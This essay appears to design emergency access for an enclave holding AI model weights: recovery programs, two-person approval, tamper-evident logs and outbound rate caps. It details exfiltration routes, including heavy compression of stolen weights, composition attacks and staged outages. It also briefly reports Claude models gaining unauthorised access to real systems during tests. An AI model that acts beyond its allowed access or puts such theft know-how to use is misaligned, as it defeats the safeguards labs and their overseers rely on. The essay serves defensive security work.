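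If one person can stop a model, then a disgruntled employee, or an intruder with an employee's key, can halt the lab's service at any time. They might do so to create an emergency and put pressure on whoever has to restore service. The lab can limit the harm by replacing the key after any unexplained stop, and by refusing to relax the rules for restoring service however long the outage lasts.

The Isolate role should only be able to close connections. If the same person could reopen a connection, an intruder could close the lab's monitoring link and open a different one. The role also shouldn't be able to close the link that carries the log.

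The Restore role is the most dangerous of the four because it affects which software runs next to the weights. An intruder may want the lab to restore an earlier version with a flaw that the lab has since fixed. The lab therefore has to remove a version from the approved list as soon as anyone finds a serious flaw in it, even if this leaves only one or two to restore.

Loading a backup creates another copy of the weights, even though the operator handles only encrypted files. The lab can label each copy, which can help it recognise a stolen copy and trace the theft but does not prevent the theft. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) hid a 128-bit label recording a time and place in one layer of a small model, and could still read it after training the model further. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the label.

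### Recovery programs in place of an open session

In many outages, an engineer repairs the failing server by opening a remote session and typing commands. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 description of the company's system for running AI models on users' data, explains that an organisation may carefully control who can open such a session, but that it is "exceptionally difficult to place enforceable limits" on what they do once inside. An administrator backing up a failing server may copy sensitive data by accident, and criminals seek out administrators' credentials to steal it.

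The SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding rules out open sessions of this kind inside a weight enclave. For emergencies, the lab can instead test and sign a set of recovery programs in advance, each of which does one job, such as restarting the key service. The operator chooses a program and a target from fixed lists, because an operator who could type any destination might use a program meant to copy a backup to a spare server to copy it somewhere else.

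Programs that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Suppose one program saves a server's memory to a file so that engineers can diagnose a crash, and another sends diagnostic files to a supplier. Running the first and then the second could send the weights to the supplier. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest having the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, or combining operations into larger units that the lab has verified alone and together.

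The lab also has to control what the programs output. Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging and can send out only logs and measurements that the company has specified and reviewed beforehand. A recovery program could likewise return a short list of error codes instead of a copy of whatever was in memory.

This approach works badly when something breaks in a way that nobody foresaw. Engineers then have to write a new program, and others have to review, test and sign it while the outage continues. If the program changes the code that controls access to the weights, the 24-hour wait that RAND recommends for SL4 also applies. Drills can reduce this problem by showing which programs are missing, but cannot eliminate it.

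The signing key also becomes a target, because anyone who can sign programs can authorise one that reads the weights. Signing should therefore require a quorum of people who are not emergency operators or approvers.

### Approvers who see the exact action

The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise a critical operation, at least one of whom must hold the highest of five clearance levels, the level for people entrusted with the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the two-person rule either through an approval system or by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. NIST adds that organisations should consider rotating the duty to make it harder for two people to conspire.

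If Dana asks to return the key service to its previous version, two of three approvers must agree. Each approver has a signing device that displays the program, its version, the machines it will affect and how long the permission will last. The device works these out from the request itself, not from a description sent by Dana's computer. The approvers' devices should run different software, so that an intruder cannot deceive all the approvers by altering one web page, as one did at Bybit.

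Each signature covers the exact request, so if an intruder changes the target after Eli has signed, the signature no longer matches and the enclave rejects the request. The enclave should check the signatures itself, because a separate approval server could fail in the same outage, and an intruder who controlled that server could report approvals that nobody gave. If the network is down, approvers can bring their devices to the building and connect them there.

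The devices show approvers what a request will do but cannot show whether the reason is genuine. An approver who sees a request to restart a failed service during a real failure will probably sign it, even if an intruder caused the failure. Approval also gives little protection when two approvers work for the same foreign government. The lab therefore has to choose recovery programs that would do little harm even if the wrong person ran them.

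### Expiry and a record that operators cannot change

A permission should expire automatically, for example after an hour, and extending it should require new approvals. The enclave has to use its own clock, since an intruder on Dana's computer could change the clock there. When the hour ends, the enclave should refuse to start another program but let the current one finish, because stopping a repair halfway may do more harm than leaving the key service broken.

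Expiry limits how long a forgotten or stolen permission remains useful. Anthropic's February 2026 report describes a related control that requires users of privileged cloud accounts to sign in again every hour. Even so, a thief with a fast connection could copy a terabyte in under 15 minutes.

The enclave should send a record of every request, approval and program to a log that neither the operators nor the approvers administer. A useful model for this log is the one where Apple publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of all the software its servers run, because Apple cannot remove entries from it undetected. A lab would not want to publish details of its emergencies, but it could give outside auditors a fingerprint of each entry, so they could later check that nobody had deleted or rewritten an entry.

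The log can also fail. If the enclave refuses every action until the log is working, an intruder can block a repair by attacking the log, but if it carries on without the log, the intruder can act unrecorded. A compromise is to put a separate recorder inside the enclave and prevent operators from erasing its entries. The recorder stores them until the connection to the log returns, while a siren or a phone call alerts the security team that someone is using emergency access.

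### How long the weights take to copy

All these protections may fail together. An intruder may find a flaw in a signed program, or recruit enough people to approve a malicious one. An outbound rate cap still restricts how much the intruder can take, because it limits in hardware how much data can leave the protected system per second.

The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the connection's speed. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. That is well within the 25 minutes a company might allow for responding to an emergency account's alarm.

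| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | What leaves in 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 188 gigabytes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 19 gigabytes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 1.9 gigabytes |

At 10 megabits per second, a thief will have copied about 0.2% of the file if the lab stops them after 25 minutes. Larger models take proportionally longer to copy. The model Brown and colleagues assumed, with 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 terabytes), would take 33 days at this speed.

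A cap works because the weights are large, which RAND identified in 2024 as an advantage for defenders. It slows theft and ordinary traffic equally, so unlike a monitoring system, it does not have to tell them apart.

The SL5 draft rightly requires hardware to enforce the cap. If the cap were only a setting, it could be misconfigured or an administrator could change it, but a network device that physically cannot send more than 10 megabits per second has no such setting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after a misconfiguration in another company's test environment let them reach the internet.

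Anthropic expected that its preliminary caps of May 2025 would eventually make it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed, even if an intruder had otherwise compromised its systems. It also thought it might one day have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection. Its February 2026 report claims only that the caps make large thefts slower and easier to detect, and it does not give the speed.

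### Whether customers can live with the cap

The SL5 draft is mainly for a lab that uses its most powerful models internally, to automate AI research. A lab that also serves customers has to send them answers through the cap, and 10 megabits per second may be enough for text. Brown and colleagues assumed that an average user receives ten pages, or 240,000 bits, a day. Ten megabits per second is 864 billion bits a day, enough for 3.6 million such users if they spread their requests evenly. In practice the lab would need spare capacity for busy hours, and agents that write code all day produce far more than ten pages.

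If each user also receives one image a day, the same connection serves about 70,000 people. Adding half an hour of speech and half an hour of video reduces that to fewer than 100. A lab could keep the cap by generating the images and video outside the enclave with less valuable models. Thiergart and colleagues suggest other ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

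Compressing the answers would allow a lower cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, asked a model to rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed them, reducing them to about 3% of their original size. If a lab could shrink all its traffic that much, it could lower the cap from 10 megabits per second to 0.3, and sending out a terabyte would take about 309 days. Customers would get shorter answers with different wording, and a computer outside the enclave would need a language model to decompress them.

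Rinberg and colleagues also tried an extreme method in which a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so that only ten bits leave the enclave. With this method, the small model solved 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed and a larger model had solved on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Some of the improvement came from asking the questions. When the small model answered its own questions, it did about as well on several tests and better on one set of competition mathematics problems. The method might suit some internal research, but it could not replace full answers for customers.

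A cap also works better if the lab restricts what kind of traffic can leave under it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends allowing a message to leave a server only if it matches a request that came in. To send the weights out, an intruder inside the enclave would then also need someone outside to keep making requests, and the lab may notice the accounts making them.

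### When the cap fails

A thief can compress the weights before copying them out. Brown and colleagues found that a thief willing to spend time and computing power repairing the model afterwards could compress it much more than companies normally do. They reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After further training, it scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. They describe this as 16-fold compression, although the figures imply about 14-fold.

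They also suggest that compression of 100-fold or more may be possible, but the evidence is weaker. It rests largely on how closely a larger model's decompressed weights matched the originals, and they did not fully test whether that model still worked. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5% to 65.5% even at about fivefold compression, though they gave it much less training afterwards. A lab should still plan for heavy compression, because a thief may accept a somewhat worse model and the methods will probably improve.

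| Compression | Time for 1 terabyte at 10 megabits per second | Share of the model that leaves in 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 days | 0.2% |
| 16-fold | 14 hours | 3% |
| 100-fold | 2.2 hours | 19% |

Even in the worst of these cases, a lab that responds within 25 minutes keeps most of the model, but a slower lab may not. The Dutch institute that intruders attacked in September 2026 took more than a day to contain the damage, which is longer than a thief would need to take the model at 16-fold compression.

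The cap gives even less protection if nobody notices the theft. At 10 megabits per second, an intruder can take 13 terabytes in 122 days, the median time that espionage groups went undetected in Mandiant's cases. To prevent the theft of an uncompressed one-terabyte model over that period, the lab would need a cap of about 0.76 megabits per second, or 0.05 if the model were compressed 16-fold. Thiergart and colleagues say that a cap can prevent theft even if the attempt goes undetected, but this is true only of a very low cap. Their draft does not set a number, because it would depend on the size of the model and the attackers the lab expects.

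Small models are hard to protect in this way. A thief can take a 1.9-gigabyte model within 25 minutes without compressing it, or a 30-gigabyte model in the same time by compressing it 16-fold. The SL5 draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs, and calls for other controls where they are not.

Limits on separate enclaves also add up. If a lab runs the same model in 20 enclaves, each limited to 10 megabits per second, an intruder who has compromised all of them can take a different part of the model from each and remove a terabyte in about 11 hours. The lab should therefore limit each model's total outbound traffic across all its enclaves, or at least raise an alarm when several send unusual amounts at once.

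Physical media bypass the cap, and a memory card smaller than a postage stamp can hold a terabyte. The SL5 draft still requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the cap, because sending a terabyte to a replacement enclave under the cap would take nine days. The courier should not be able to decrypt the contents, and only approved chips at the destination should be able to obtain the key. The draft also requires at least two people with the highest clearance to be present in the protected area, which makes it harder for one of them to leave with an extra copy.

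No emergency role should be able to raise the cap, because the cap won't stop a thief who can raise it. If the lab needs a faster connection, staff should have to replace the hardware in person, after a review that takes at least a day. They should never be able to do this during an emergency, because that would give intruders a reason to cause one.

### No access, access on request, or a standing account

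Some engineers would object that this design still allows too much access, and others that it allows too little.

In Apple's view, nobody should have privileged access to a running server, even during an outage. If that access does not exist, an intruder cannot steal or misuse it, and nobody has to judge under pressure whether an emergency justifies using it. Apple also rules out any way of expanding access while the server is running, such as loading extra software. Outside researchers can check these promises because Apple publishes the software, and users' devices will not send data to a server running anything else.

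Apple has run AI models for the public under this rule. In June 2026 it extended the rule to Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA accelerators, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Where a compromised component could expose users' data, Apple checks the software against security hardware from at least two independent suppliers. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

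But Apple designed the system to protect users' data, not weights. Its servers delete each user's data after answering and make their stored data unreadable at every restart, so staff can presumably restart or replace a broken server without losing anything important. A training run, by contrast, may have weeks of progress to recover. Apple also still decides which software its servers run, so the people who approve new versions now have the most power. A weight enclave can apply Apple's rule to reading the weights and still allow a few narrow repairs.

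A second approach is to create emergency access only when someone requests it. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) proposes emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and can only ask for them. Several people must approve the request, the permissions expire quickly, and each use alerts the security team. A stolen credential therefore gives no access by itself, and a thief who tries to use it has to send a request that the approvers will see.

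Two of the three authors work for a company that develops this kind of technology, and one of their arguments is weak. The intruders who broke into Microsoft in 2023 used a forgotten test account without MFA, but they describe it as exactly the kind of elevated account that companies keep for emergencies. Their proposal also does not explain what happens when the approval system is unavailable.

That omission is the best argument for a standing account. An approval system is also software, and it may well depend on the same network, identity platform or staff as whatever has failed. Ana, Ben and Chloe locked themselves out because every activation needed an approver. Cloudflare's outages lasted longer because its own security products kept engineers from their tools. Emergency access exists for failures that nobody predicted, so a lab can't be sure in advance which approvals will still work.

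This argument is convincing for repairing sign-in and stopping a model, because the lab can reverse the damage from misuse. It is much less convincing for reading weights, because the lab cannot reverse a theft and can usually wait for normal approval. The lab should therefore keep standing power to repair sign-in and stop models, create the power to restore only when someone requests it, and give nobody emergency access to readable weights.

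### A real outage

Suppose that at 2:00 on a Saturday morning, a faulty update stops the key service from issuing keys. Servers already running still have the key in memory, but any that restart cannot load the model, and by 2:15 customers are seeing errors.

Dana, who is on duty, asks to return the key service to its previous version. Eli does not answer his phone, but the other two approvers check the request on their devices and sign it by 2:40. The program runs, the accelerators prove their identity, and the service recovers by 3:00 without anyone handling readable weights. The security team has received a call about the emergency access and can see one approved program in the log.

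Now suppose the cause is an expired certificate that the previous version also uses. Dana's program runs but does not help, and the lab has no program for installing a new certificate. An engineer writes one in an hour, but the lab's rules require a day's wait because the new program changes how the enclave decides which chips to trust. The service returns on Sunday morning.

With an open session, Dana might have fixed the problem in 20 minutes. The lab has accepted a longer outage to avoid a small chance of losing the weights, and it gains nothing from that choice this weekend. Its managers have to accept this tradeoff in advance, because they will be tempted to make an exception during an outage. Afterwards, the lab can add a certificate program to its set and create an alert for certificates about to expire.

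### An intruder who stages an outage

Suppose instead that a state intruder controls the office tenant, has stolen the key and PIN Dana uses in the enclave, and disrupts the key service from outside on a holiday weekend.

The first attempt is a message, apparently from the head of infrastructure, asking the engineers on duty to connect a laptop to the enclave and raise the outbound cap so that a supplier can receive diagnostic files. The engineers cannot comply even if they believe the message, because no emergency role can raise the cap and the enclave runs only software that the lab has signed. One of them phones the head of infrastructure on a number from a printed list and learns that the message is fake.

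The intruder then breaks into the enclave workstation and uses Dana's credentials to request a genuine recovery program. This may well succeed, because the service is down and the request looks sensible enough for two approvers to sign. But the program only restarts the key service, and the intruder learns only that it ran. Dana gets a notice on her own phone about a request she did not make and calls the security team.

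The third attempt is more dangerous. The intruder knows of a flaw in an old version of the software that loads the model, and requests a return to that version. If the lab has removed that version from the approved list, the attempt fails. If nobody has updated the list, the approvers may sign the request, and the intruder may be able to run code beside the weights. That code might be able to read the weights on current chips, but it should be unable to on chips that fully isolate their memory.

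The cap is then the main defence left. The intruder has to compress the weights and send them out at 10 megabits per second, disguised as answers to customers. If the security team closes the connection within 25 minutes, the intruder will have at most a few percent of the model, with 16-fold compression. If the team assumes the strange traffic is a side effect of the outage and waits until morning, the intruder may have most of the model. Staff should therefore never mute alarms during an outage, and someone not working on the repair should watch the outbound traffic.

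An intruder with more resources might recruit two approvers and a quorum of the people who sign programs. Together they could authorise a program that reads the weights and run it with all the required approvals. The record outside their control might expose them, and the cap would still slow the copying. This is much harder than stealing one account, but the most capable states have succeeded at comparably difficult operations.

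### What would make it a hidden backdoor

Emergency access to a weight enclave becomes a hidden backdoor if it can be used to reach the weights or the controls that protect them, and if it has any of four properties that an assessor can test for.

| Property | How an assessor can test for it |
|---|---|
| Undocumented | Compare every account, key, program and network connection in the enclave with the list that the lab has given the assessor |
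| Unalarmed | Use each route without warning the security team, and time its response |
| Usable by one person | Ask one custodian, with everything that person can reach, to get as far as possible |
| Able to widen its own powers | Sign in with each role and try to add a permission, extend the time limit, sign a program, silence the alarm or raise the cap |

A route is "undocumented" here if the people responsible for checking the enclave do not know about it. A maintenance account that a supplier left on a network device would count, even if nobody at the lab knew about it. The lab does not need to publish its emergency routes.

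One person can use the Stop and Isolate roles alone, but neither role gives access to the weights, so neither is a backdoor. The assessor should confirm this by using each role and checking whether it exposes the weights. For example, a program that halts a model might first save the contents of its memory, including the weights, to an ordinary disk.

A role's ability to widen its own powers is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the role may look harmless when it is inspected. An operator who can restart a service and edit the list of approved programs can eventually do anything. An ordinary Entra emergency account can widen its own powers by design, because it is a Global Administrator. That is acceptable for repairing an office tenant, as long as nothing in the tenant gives access to the enclave.
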